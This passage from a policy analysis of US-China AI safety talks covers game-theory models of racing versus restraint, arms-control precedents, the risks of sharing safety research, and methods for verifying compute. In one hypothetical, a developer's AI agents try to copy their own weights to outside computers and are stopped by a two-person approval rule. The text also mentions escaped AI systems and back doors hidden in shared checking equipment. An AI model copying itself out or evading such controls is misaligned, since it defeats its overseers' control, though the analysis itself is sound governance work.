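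Both governments would hesitate to send such evidence unless they had settled the details beforehand. Full records from the gas company would show where its defences had failed, which American spies could use. A short list of server addresses and a copy of the malicious program would reveal much less. The governments could agree on this minimum in an afternoon, but officials might need days if they first discussed it during an attack. Kyle Chan of Brookings has said that cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but that distrust could get in the way, according to EconoTimes.

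### Military AI in wider forums

The Lima statement is unusual because neither government has recently accepted much on military AI in larger groups. Both endorsed a general call for responsible use at a conference in The Hague in February 2023. At the next conference, in Seoul in September 2024, the United States endorsed a more detailed document but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a set of principles, but China and the United States did not.

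At the UN General Assembly in December 2025, more than 150 countries supported a resolution on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human action. The United States voted against it, though it had supported a similar one in 2023, and China abstained both times. Neither resolution was binding, so a vote in favor would only have expressed support. The Trump administration objects to international rules on AI in general.

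China and the United States might still accept the same wording in private, because signing a global text gives every other signatory, not just one rival, the right to judge their behaviour. But the votes make it harder to argue that the Lima statement was the first of a series. In the two years since, neither country has joined a new international text on military AI that requires more of it.

### Separate from the technology contest, or too thin to be tested by it?

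The two governments may have learned to keep AI safety separate from their contest over technology. At the 2024 meeting in Geneva, Chinese officials complained about chip controls. In New York in 2026, the two sides left chip controls out and reached an agreement within a week. In October the US government told its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, and in November it restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad. China protested but did not withdraw from the dialogue.

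However, Beijing did not have to drop its complaint about the chip controls to talk about AI. Loosening them was one of Xi's main requests to Trump that same week, according to Roytburg. At the time of the Geneva meeting on AI, that meeting was one of the few places where Chinese officials could raise the complaint. By September 2026 they could raise it in a trade negotiation and at a summit.

The AI talks also share institutions with the trade talks. Global Times reported that Beijing counts the New York session as part of the trade consultations. Bessent has led for the United States on both subjects. This may help at first, since the officials already meet often and can speak for their leaders. But a collapse of the trade talks could also end the AI talks, even without a dispute over AI.

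The other explanation is that the AI talks have survived because they require so little of either government. Leaving would not free a government from any obligation, since neither has promised to open a laboratory, delay a model or publish a test. The government that left would also lose a useful source of information and look irresponsible to other countries. If so, Beijing's staying in the talks after the November chip rule does not show that it regards AI safety as a separate matter, because it would have stayed either way.

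The second reading fits the evidence better so far. The two governments have usefully kept chip controls off the agenda of one session and shown that a new restriction does not automatically end contact. But they have not yet used the dialogue to do anything that either would find uncomfortable. Either government would find it uncomfortable to send the first alert about a failure by one of its own leading companies, particularly if the other could use the alert to justify new sanctions.

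Scheduled events may show, sooner than an accident would, whether the AI talks depend on the trade truce. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, and the truce expires on 10 January 2027. If the truce broke down and officials still met to fill in the missing details of the channel, it would be much more plausible that AI safety had become a separate subject. If the AI meetings stopped as well, the dialogue would look more like a benefit of the truce.

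## How AI security differs from military and economic matters

AI security does not work quite like trade or arms control, even though trade officials run the AI dialogue and its planned warning channel resembles a military hotline. A broken tariff deal costs the other country some money, while a broken arms treaty may leave it open to attack. Some promises about AI would be as dangerous to rely on as an arms treaty, but others need less trust than a tariff deal because neither country would gain by breaking them.

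### Why trade is easier to agree on than arms

States cooperate much more on trade than on security, even though no world government enforces either trade deals or arms treaties. Lipson (1984), in *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs*, compared the two using the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does best by cheating while the other keeps its word. He attributed the difference to how much a state loses from a single betrayal and how well it can monitor its partner. Trading partners deal with each other constantly, lose little if one of them cheats, and usually detect the cheating quickly.

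Lipson drew on the work of the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who showed that cooperation depends on how much the players care about future rounds. Suppose a deal is worth 4 a year to each country while both keep it, and 2 a year after it collapses. A country that cheats gets 5 a year until its partner notices, and then the deal ends for good. Let *w* be the weight a government puts on each year compared with the year before. If the partner notices after one year, keeping the deal is worth 4/(1 − *w*) and cheating is worth 5 + 2*w*/(1 − *w*), so keeping it is better if *w* is above 1/3. Almost any government cares that much about next year. If the partner takes three years to notice, keeping the deal is better only if *w* is above about 0.69. If one betrayal settles the whole contest, there are no later rounds, so cheating is the better choice.

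Tariffs are public, so exporters notice a broken promise as soon as customs charges them more. Subtler barriers, such as product rules written to favour local firms, are harder to spot. Lipson considered making these barriers more visible a major accomplishment of the Tokyo Round, the trade negotiations of the 1970s. He also recalled that American opponents of SALT II, the 1979 treaty on long-range missiles, emphasised how hard it would be to monitor Soviet compliance.

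The contrast between military and economic matters has exceptions. On 15 August 1971 the United States suddenly stopped exchanging dollars for gold, leaving other governments no time to respond. China's rare-earth controls of 2025 stopped production at an American car factory within weeks. Lipson's argument applies better to the soybean trade than to the trade in rare-earth magnets.

*Security regimes* (Jervis, 1982) gives further reasons why states find it harder to establish lasting rules for security than for trade. Many security concerns are competitive by nature, mistakes can be disastrous, and a state has trouble working out how much security it has or needs. This last difficulty is acute in AI because nobody knows whether a nine-month lead is enough to be safe, whereas a government can count the soybeans it has sold.

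Jervis found one set of security rules that worked, the Concert of Europe. After defeating Napoleon, the great powers sharply moderated their rivalry because each expected the others to do the same. He did not think American-Soviet relations in 1982 met this standard, because the rules the superpowers followed had little influence beyond that of their immediate interests. The AI arrangements of 2026 do not meet it either.

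### Where AI security fits

The table compares AI security with an ordinary trade deal, such as the tariff cuts the Board of Trade is working on, and with limits on nuclear weapons.

| | Trade | Nuclear arms control | AI security |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the two sides exchange | Lower tariffs and access to markets | Limits on weapons and information about them | So far, views and a promise of warnings; perhaps test results or limits later |
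| Cost of being cheated | Lost sales | Possibly the ability to deter an attack | Small for most exchanges of advice, possibly enormous for a limit on development |
| Speed of harm | Usually months | Years for a secret build-up, minutes for an attack | Hours for a cyberattack, months or years for a lost lead |
| Ease of observation | High for tariffs, lower for subsidies | High for missile silos, low for stored warheads | Fairly high for large data centres, low for what they are doing |
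| Who controls the technology | Mostly companies | Governments | Mostly companies, and anyone with a copy of an open-weight model |
| Who else can cause harm | Other trading countries | Other nuclear states and perhaps terrorists | Other states, terrorists, criminals and AI systems themselves |
| Whether a rival's failure hurts you | Sometimes, through lost customers and suppliers | Yes for an accidental launch, no for a missile that doesn't work | Yes for an escaped AI system, no for a military AI project that doesn't work |

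The last row is the strongest reason to think that cooperation could be easier on AI security than on arms control. Castro (2025), in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, distinguishes AI failures that stay inside a country, such as a self-driving car malfunctioning in Shenzhen, from those that endanger people everywhere, such as a model that makes it easy to automate cyberattacks. Castro adds that a major failure in one country would bring a global backlash against developers in both. That seems right for a disaster, but a smaller failure can help a rival. When closed American models refused to help Hugging Face defend itself, its team turned to a Chinese one.

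The Concert of Europe was also partly due to the fear that one country's failure would spread. In *From Balance to Concert*, Jervis wrote that European governments after 1815 thought a revolution in one country could set off others. In 1854 the king of Prussia promised to defend Austria against revolution, though he found Austria inconvenient and scheming. He wrote that he would do so "from pure love of Prussia, from self-preservation."

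Britain and France worried less about revolutions spreading. Both, especially Britain, saw the proposed interventions as a cover for other countries' narrow interests, much as some in Beijing see American proposals on AI safety. A shared danger is therefore a good basis for cooperation only if both governments believe in it. The Concert is also a discouraging precedent because Jervis found only three such periods in modern history, each following a great war against a country that had tried to dominate the others.

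Loss of control also differs from war in that a government cannot protect itself by giving way to a rival. Giving way can often prevent a war, and a rival that knows this can demand concessions. But concessions would not protect either country from an AI system that escaped from a laboratory in the other, so each depends on the other's precautions as well as its own.

### Sullivan's comparison with nuclear arms control

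Sullivan thinks arms control is a useful precedent for AI diplomacy, but he lists five differences: verification, dual use, threats that do not come from states, private developers, and uncertainty about what AI will be able to do. Some make agreement harder, while others make it easier or matter less than he suggests.

Sullivan contrasts verifying missiles and warheads, which have detectable signatures, with verifying algorithms, whose full abilities are hard to discern even for someone who has a copy. This contrast holds for an AI system's abilities but is weaker for the equipment needed to build one. Cottier and Bye estimated the capacity of Huawei's Horinger data centre partly from satellite images. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that a large training run needs so many chips and so much power that it can leave evidence before the model is finished. This evidence becomes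 less useful as algorithms improve, because a developer can then get the same abilities from a smaller run.

Arms control has mostly dealt with states that threaten each other, whereas AI also brings threats from terrorists and from AI systems themselves. Sullivan sees both challenges and opportunities in this. Cold War history suggests that the opportunities are real. Washington and Moscow worked together on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, during the Vietnam War, because neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons. Their rivalry hindered them little because the treaty mainly restricted other countries. Washington and Beijing have a similar interest in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists, but this is harder because a terrorist can copy a model far more easily than a government can build a nuclear weapon.

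Sullivan also points out that private companies, rather than the government, lead AI development in the United States. In China, too, companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek build the leading models. This brings more people into any negotiation, but governments have dealt with private industry before. Chemical companies worried that inspectors would learn their trade secrets and pressed for limits on inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, but the treaty still has an intrusive inspection system. Both governments also showed in 2026 that they can overrule their companies. Washington made Anthropic withdraw two models, and Beijing blocked most of the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies wanted to import. Open-weight models are a harder problem because neither their developers nor any government can recall them after release.

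The last difference Sullivan describes is that nobody knows how far or how fast AI will advance, whereas with nuclear weapons "you basically knew what you were dealing with". He exaggerates how well people understood nuclear weapons at the time. In March 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb that they expected to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT, and it released the energy of 15 million. But forecasts about AI vary more widely. Some forecasters expect the technology to take decades to spread, while others expect superintelligence within a few years.

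However, uncertainty about how decisive AI will be can make some agreements easier to reach. Daley considers a deal in which each country warns the other before a very large training run. A government that was sure it would win a lasting advantage would refuse, because a warning would help its rival respond. One that thought it might either take the lead or be surprised by its rival would have more reason to sign.

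### When civilian and military uses look alike

Sullivan's remaining difference, dual use, needs the most correction. He writes that the line between peaceful nuclear power and nuclear weapons is fairly straightforward, but the American officials who had to draw it did not find it so. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb. A 1963 US intelligence estimate described the early stages of a plutonium weapons programme as "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program".

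In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) quote that estimate in explaining why states have managed to control some dual-use technologies but not others. They argue that dual use cannot be an obstacle in itself, because almost all weapons are related to some civilian technology. In their view, control depends on how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones and how widely armies and industries use the technology. Inspectors need to see more when the uses look alike, and if the technology is also widespread, they learn more about things the agreement does not cover.

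| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970: treaties with several kinds of checks | Warships: treaties that relied on each country's own intelligence |
| Military and civilian uses hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: a treaty with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, and satellites since 1970: talks but no limits on building weapons |

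Nuclear inspections were acceptable because nuclear technology has few uses. An inspector at a power station in West Germany learned a lot about the country's reactors but very little about its tanks. Vaynman and Volpe describe a "dead zone" for arms control, where a government has to reveal a lot to prove that it is keeping an agreement, and anything it reveals could help an enemy.

They tested the idea on 24 weapon technologies, dividing some into periods to make 29 cases. The most persuasive evidence comes from technologies that changed over time. In 1964 Washington and Moscow discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch facilities as the missile forces, so the Americans asked to inspect both. Moscow refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s new missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and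 still took off from well-known open sites. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

Limits on space weapons became harder to negotiate over time. American intelligence could identify the purpose of most early satellites, and in 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit without requiring inspections. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage one. Satellites had also become important to ordinary military operations and to business. Three attempts to limit anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In June 1979, while the first of these talks was stalled, the two countries signed the SALT II treaty on missiles. They distrusted each other equally in both negotiations, so distrust alone cannot explain why only the missile talks succeeded.

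Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. A military AI system may differ from a civilian one only in its code, so an inspector would need access to its inner workings to tell them apart. Because armies, spies and companies will use AI for so many things, that access could reveal far more than whether a country was keeping an agreement. If Chinese inspectors examined an American model to confirm that it did not choose bombing targets, they might also learn how it sorts intelligence reports and how its developer trained it.

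Daley places large computing clusters between missile silos and biotechnology. A cluster is a big industrial installation that outsiders can find, like a silo. But it can serve civilian research, commercial products, intelligence agencies and weapons designers, just as a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. A limit on the size of training runs would therefore be easier to check than a limit on military AI, but secrecy would still be a problem.

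The prediction about AI has weaker support than the findings about missiles and satellites, because AI was not among the 24 technologies that Vaynman and Volpe studied. They left out technologies that only support or improve weapons, such as microprocessors, and much military AI fits that description. Only five of their cases fall in the dead zone, and governments agreed to ban one of them, biological weapons, though without inspections.

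The theory also concerns limits on weapons, so it has little bearing on warnings about accidents or advice on keeping terrorists away from a model. Vaynman and Volpe themselves suggest that governments could limit how others use AI instead of what AI they possess. For example, a ban on AI attacks against hospitals would not require anyone to open a laboratory to inspectors. But a government would learn of a violation only after the damage was done.

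### How much trust restraint needs

How much trust the two governments need depends on what each could win or lose, as a simple game shows. Suppose China and the United States each choose whether to race to build a more powerful AI system or hold back. In this example, with invented payoffs, each gets 4 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

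The two governments are in a Stag Hunt, a game in which each side does best by cooperating if it is confident enough that the other will too. If *p* is the probability that the other side holds back, holding back is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better if *p* is above 2/3.

If the reward for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 2 + 3*p*, so holding back would be better only if *p* were above 2, which is impossible. Even a government certain that its rival would hold back would race, because 5 is more than 4. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and more trust does not help. Repeated dealings might help, as they do in trade, but not if the first country to cheat gains an advantage that the other can never overcome. Much of Katzke and Futerman's disagreement with the supporters of an American lead is about whether the reward for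 racing alone is above or below 4.

If the reward returns to 3 and being cheated does less harm, so that a country that holds back against a racer gets 1.5 instead of 0, then holding back is worth 1.5 + 2.5*p* and is the better choice when *p* is above 1/3. The required level of trust has halved, although neither government likes restraint any more than before. Jervis described this effect in 1978. A warning channel could have this effect if a government learned through it early enough that its rival had started to race.

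The channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 would do little of this, because it covers incidents rather than development. Daley's proposed notice of large training runs is much closer to what the game requires. But a government that meant to cheat would not announce its own run, so the other side would also need an independent way to detect it. In the version of the game where racing alone is worth 5, even a warning would not be enough, because racing is still better at every level of trust when the cheated country gets 1.5.

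### Three dangers, three different games

Military advantage comes closest to the version in which racing alone is worth 5. *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (Qi, 2026) describes a "classic zero-sum dynamic" in which neither country is likely to make concessions on military AI unprompted. If China's AI is better than America's at finding submarines, China gains at America's expense, and a hotline between the two countries would not change that.

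Military accidents are different, because a fight that neither government intended would hurt both. Qi proposes a narrow channel for finding out whether an AI-related anomaly is real, faked or spreading. Officials would quickly exchange facts such as when it happened, which sector it affected and what they had done to contain it, without trying to settle who was to blame. Neither government would have to give up any weapon to use the channel.

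Countries can often guard against terrorists misusing AI without trusting each other. Suppose each country gets a benefit of 4 if both make their models refuse to help with pathogens, and 2 if neither does. If only one does, it gets 2.5 and the other gets 3. Each country is better off adding the safeguards whatever its rival does, since 4 is more than 3 and 2.5 is more than 2. A government in this position should add them without waiting for its rival, and talks are useful mainly for comparing methods.

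Open-weight models make misuse harder to deal with. If the United States stopped its companies from releasing such a model while China allowed an equally dangerous one, terrorists could download the Chinese model, and American companies would have lost users without preventing misuse. Restricting open models is therefore a Stag Hunt, even though both governments fear the same terrorists. A country that acts alone might get a payoff of 1 instead of 2.5, so it should act only if it thinks the probability that the other will follow is above one half.

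Loss of control changes the game because a country that races endangers itself as well as its rival. By holding back, it can always remove its own contribution to the danger, though not its rival's. In the version where racing alone is worth 5, no amount of trust is enough to justify holding back. This changes if each country that races creates a danger that reduces both countries' payoffs by *c* on average. Racing alone is then worth 5 − *c*, holding back against a racer is worth −*c*, and each country gets 2 − 2*c* if both race. Holding back is better if *p* is above 2 − *c*. If *c* is 1.5, which could mean a 10 per cent chance of a disaster valued at −15, a government needs to be more than 50 per cent sure that the other will hold back. If *c* is 2, any trust at all is enough.

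For this danger, a government's belief about the technology can partly replace trust in its rival. A government that puts *c* at 0.5 will race even if it is certain its rival will hold back. Convincing it that the danger is larger would accomplish more than reassuring it about its rival's intentions.

It is hard for outsiders to tell how large each government thinks the danger is. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 44 American and Chinese documents and found at least moderate overlap on every major risk they tracked except privacy. But they had collected the documents by April 2024, before Trump returned to office, and two governments can list the same risk while disagreeing about its size.

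The three dangers are hard to separate in practice because one AI system can create all of them. A more capable model may be harder to control, more useful to terrorists and better at finding submarines. If the military benefit raises the reward for racing alone from 5 to 5.5 while *c* stays at 1.5, holding back is only as good as racing, even with complete trust. The two governments may therefore refuse to slow down even if they agree entirely about loss of control.

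### Is AI really special?

Most of these features also appear in older technologies, so one could reasonably argue that AI needs no separate theory. Biological weapons are the closest parallel for misuse and loss of control. The equipment for making them has many civilian uses, private companies own much of it, and terrorists might obtain it. A pathogen can also harm the country that made it. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people nearby.

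But governments could give up biological weapons more easily than they could give up advanced AI, which neither Washington nor Beijing thinks it can do without. President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, three years before the international ban, partly because the United States had nuclear weapons and did not think it needed unreliable biological ones. In terms of the game, Washington saw little reward for racing alone, while the Soviet government saw a larger one and cheated on the ban.

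Cyber operations are a better guide to the military side of AI. Vaynman and Volpe found that governments had considered limits on cyber weapons but never agreed on any. The 2015 agreement between the United States and China covered only commercial hacking, and it reportedly did not last. AI systems that break into computers are themselves cyber weapons, so efforts to limit them face the same difficulties.

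Aviation safety shows how well rivals can cooperate when an accident helps nobody. In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Two years later the Soviet Union, the United States and Japan agreed to improve communication between their air traffic controllers for flights over the North Pacific. After a Boeing 737 crashed in southern China in March 2022, American investigators in Washington helped to read its cockpit voice recorder while the two governments were quarrelling over Taiwan and chips.

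Sharing AI safety research can be riskier than sharing the findings of an air crash investigation. An engineer who learns exactly how a model's safeguards failed may also learn how to defeat them, whereas knowing why an airliner crashed is little help in shooting one down. Castro thinks that joint work on testing and incidents requires only technical competence, not trust. This may be true of much of that work, but it is too optimistic for tests that reveal dangerous abilities.

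The objection is right that each of AI's problems has a precedent. But governments could make separate arrangements for germs, hacking and airliners, and with AI they often have to deal with similar problems in a single model. If the comparison with these older technologies holds, the AI dialogue should make progress on accident reports and safeguards against terrorists well before it produces any limit on military AI, even if relations between the two countries improve a great deal. An early agreement to limit military AI, with inspections, would be strong evidence against the comparison.

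## Whether the two can share safety knowledge and check each other's promises

People who disagree about cooperating with China on AI often disagree about whether sharing safety research is too risky and whether each country can check the other's promises. Many supporters of an American lead fear that sharing this research would help China catch up, and McGuire doubts that Washington could check whether China kept a promise to hold back. Sheehan thinks the two governments could share a lot at little risk, and Katzke and Futerman think even quite poor checks could support a treaty. Both sides are right about some kinds of knowledge and some promises.

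### What sharing could give away

Sharing safety research can strengthen a rival because the same work often makes a model more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. This makes models safer, but it also did a lot to turn chatbots into products people would pay for.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), describes four risks. Joint work could advance dangerous AI abilities everywhere. It could help the rival more than the country that is ahead. It could expose secrets that have little to do with AI, for example if researchers needed details of a power grid to estimate how badly an AI system could damage it. And it could let a hostile partner do harm, perhaps by hiding a back door in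 shared software. The paper rates four areas of research by how serious each risk is:

| | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
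| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident. They are the best suited to cooperation because they mostly record what both sides already know. Verification methods confirm a claim a developer has already made, such as how much computing a training run used, so they need not reveal much new information. The main worry is that a partner could build a back door into the checking equipment and use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the equipment in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

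Sharing infrastructure is riskier because a computing cluster built for safety research could also train a model for harmful purposes. Evaluations test what a model can do. A good one has to draw out the model's best performance, and the techniques for doing so can also improve products. For instance, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its answers on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their systems.

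These ratings are the judgement of 22 specialists, not measurements, and they leave out the benefits of cooperation. That omission is large because tests for dangerous abilities, which are among the riskier things to share, are also what Sheehan most wants the two countries to compare. Bessent's plan to exchange good practices for testing could involve either safer or riskier knowledge. A rule about when a developer must test a model is a protocol and fairly safe to share, but the test questions may not be.

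### Topics on which the two countries' documents agree

Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, to find topics for talks. The documents ranged from regulations to companies' reports on their models. Researchers who read both languages marked 430 passages about particular risks or ways of governing AI, and two of them then graded how closely the countries agreed on each subject.

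The agreement was strongest on ordinary product quality. Both countries wanted AI to work reliably and users to know more about the systems they deal with. Both also saw AI as useful for safety, for example in detecting cyberattacks. The overlap on dangerous capabilities was only moderate, partly because the two sides thought about them differently. A benchmark from a Chinese state-linked institute listed hazardous chemicals as a type of illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. The Biden administration asked how much AI would add to what a weapon-maker could already find out.

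Overlap was weak on requiring developers to disclose information and on controlling inputs such as computing power. A limit on training would depend heavily on both measures.

Much of the American evidence became outdated when Trump returned to office. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from a Biden order that Trump revoked in January 2025. The results are therefore a better guide to what Chinese and American specialists could usefully discuss than to what either government would now accept. Siddiqui and colleagues propose leaving commercial product safety to standards bodies and having the governments discuss tests for dangerous abilities and ways to keep advanced AI from terrorists.

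### Locks for a rival's weapons

In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of a permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Washington had a selfish reason to help, because a Soviet weapon fired by a rogue officer could have started a war. It was able to help because the early locks were simple enough to explain without describing the bomb. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who also worked on the study of Chinese and American documents, examines such cases in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024).

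But engineers built later locks deep into the warhead, so explaining the locks could reveal how the warhead worked. When China asked for help with such locks in the 1990s, the Clinton administration refused for this reason.

Ding argues that the complexity of a technology affects how rivals can share it. A diplomat can explain a simple idea in a conversation, but engineers have to teach each other the know-how behind a complicated system in person, over months or years. This takes working relationships that rivals often lack. American and Russian weapons scientists built such relationships after the Cold War while improving the protection of Russian nuclear material.

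China and the United States have had some success too, opening a nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016. But strategic competition has since "derailed official engagement on nuclear security", according to NTI (2026), a Washington organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers. In July 2026 NTI and two Chinese organisations held unofficial talks at the centre. Keeping nuclear material from thieves gives neither country an advantage over the other, so the risk of sharing knowledge doesn't seem to be why the official work stopped.

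### One AI method to share and one to keep

Suppose an American developer finds that its AI agents sometimes try to copy themselves to outside computers. It responds by requiring two employees to approve any transfer of a model's weights, using a separate machine that the agents cannot reach. The developer could explain this rule to a Chinese competitor in a page without revealing anything about how the model was trained, and Americans would be safer if Chinese agents could not escape either. The developer would keep the details of its approval machine secret, much as Washington could explain how a lock works without giving anyone the codes.

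The rule might help the Chinese company a little, since it could use its agents with more confidence, but preventing an escape seems worth that.

A test of whether a model can help make a virus more contagious is much harder to share. A realistic test needs a list of the steps where trained biologists usually fail, the correct solution to each, and the prompts that get the best answers from the model, so the answer key would be close to a manual for making such a virus. Even without the answers, a team that wanted a weapon could use the questions to train its model until it did well on them.

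The two governments could still tell each other that they run such tests, how they choose the examiners, and what score triggers extra safeguards. They could also agree on a laboratory to hold the questions and report only the result. Bucknall and colleagues cite early trials of secure systems that keep test data private during an evaluation.

### Enough openness, but not too much

The two governments could go further and promise to limit something, but rivals rarely make such agreements. The usual explanation, that each fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete according to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019). A state can prove that it is keeping its word by letting the other side inspect what it is doing. With good enough monitoring, the other side would catch any cheating quickly and would not need to rely on trust.

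Inspectors may learn how to defeat the country they are inspecting. An agreement therefore needs enough openness to reveal cheating, but not so much that it exposes weaknesses the other side would choose to exploit.

An invented example shows when inspections can work for both governments. A country that would gain 6 points by cheating undetected and lose 4 if caught keeps its promise if the chance of detection is above 60 per cent. But inspections that detect more cheating also reveal more military secrets. To the inspecting government, these secrets are worth 6 points times the chance of detection, and it would break the agreement to exploit secrets worth more than 5 points. Inspections are therefore safe up to a detection rate of about 83 per cent, and any rate between 60 and 83 per cent satisfies both governments. If the sites hold more secrets and the 6 becomes 10, inspections are safe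 only up to 50 per cent, so no level of inspection satisfies both. If satellites alone could detect more than 60 per cent of cheating, inspectors would be unnecessary.

Iraq, for example, had suspended its programmes to build weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors because it feared Washington would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The fear had some basis, since American intelligence reportedly penetrated the UN inspection team. Coe and Vaynman argue that the inspections never reassured the world and that this contributed to the 2003 war.

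Washington and Moscow worked around this problem when they negotiated the 1987 treaty that abolished their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. It later proposed continuously monitoring a single production plant, with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing details of other missiles. Soviet leaders meanwhile concluded that their generals were hiding incompetence more than military strength.

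Coe and Vaynman expect agreements to be easier with a neutral inspector, with better sensors that work from outside, or between open societies. The last condition is a problem for China and the United States because China is less open. China can already learn a lot about American data centres from building permits and company reports. Inspections would therefore benefit the United States more, while exposing more of what China keeps secret.

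This trade-off is why Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be so hard to control. But the checks researchers have proposed since 2025 differ greatly in how much they reveal.

### Counting chips and data centres

Counting AI chips is possible because very few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the specialised memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. Under a tracking system, officials would register each chip at the factory and follow it through packaging and shipping to a known data centre, so a missing shipment would show up in the records.

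*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and concluded that this system would be technically sufficient today for new chips. It did not assess the considerable legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. Each government would learn from the register how many chips the other had and where they were, and could use it as a list of targets in a war. China would also have to let outsiders count the output of its own chip factories, which would show how well it was coping with American export controls.

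Tracking new chips does not account for those already sold. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings housing only about 15 per cent. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, so governments could find more. Even so, hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

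Under an AI agreement, each government would have to declare its existing chips and search for any the other left out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends focusing on the chips because undeclared data centres are hard to find.

### Watching from outside

Analysts identify data centres in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. Infrared cameras can also show the heat the centres give off, and electricity records can show their large, steady demand. Satellites need no permission and reveal only what is visible from above, so they largely avoid Coe and Vaynman's problem. Analysts already use them this way, as in Cottier and Bye's estimate for Huawei's Horinger site.

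Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellites reliable for identifying data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s. Smaller ones start to look like many other buildings. A state could also try to hide a data centre, perhaps on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or cameras would reveal one there, though it is unclear whether anyone could build one large enough to train a frontier model.

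Outside observers also have difficulty telling what the computers are doing, because a climate simulation can use as much power as training an AI model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of twenty proposed mechanisms, rates power monitoring as ready for finding large clusters but not ready, by itself, for identifying AI training. Nobody has published an estimate of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm.

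### Inspectors, cameras and cables

Inspectors at a declared data centre could count the chips, check seals and look for unreported equipment, and cameras could monitor the site between visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency already does this kind of work at nuclear sites, so the basic methods are ready. But inspectors would not find undeclared data centres unless they could also demand access to suspicious buildings. They would also learn something about the owner's hardware and security systems, which could help a spy.

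An inspector also cannot see what a chip is calculating. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests limiting the speed of the connections between chips. Thousands of chips training a large model together have to exchange data constantly, whereas chips answering users' questions can work in small groups. Slow connections would therefore make it hard for a company to train a large new model but allow it to keep running its existing ones.

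An inspector could check the connections without examining any model. This is fairly similar to the sensor at the missile plant, which let inspectors check one fact without revealing other secrets. But developers are learning to train models across distant sites with much less data passing between them, so the limits would have to become stricter. The draft treaty would require owners to switch off their chips if no available method could show that the chips were not doing prohibited work.

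### Records of training runs

A developer could keep a record of each large training run, including the data it used and copies of the model saved at regular intervals. Inspectors would pick some intervals at random, repeat the calculations and compare the results with the saved copies. This would catch a company that declared a harmless run but trained something else.

Inspectors could check the run by repeating only part of it. Suppose a developer divides its record into 1,000 parts and has falsified 50 of them. If inspectors repeat 60 parts chosen at random, the chance that they miss every false one is about 0.95⁶⁰, or 5 per cent. They would therefore catch the developer about 95 per cent of the time, using 6 per cent of the computing that the original run required.

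These records would contain some of the developer's most valuable secrets. The repeated calculations would have to run on sealed computers that neither side could copy from, or the developer would have to use cryptography to prove what it did without revealing the model. Ansari counts cryptographic proofs of training among the least mature mechanisms in the review.

The sealed computers raise another difficulty because neither side would trust the other's processors to do the checking. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record evidence of everything that enters and leaves a cluster without needing a processor that both sides trust. This evidence would help inspectors test a developer's claims about a declared cluster, but it would not reveal an undeclared one.

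### Chips that report their own use

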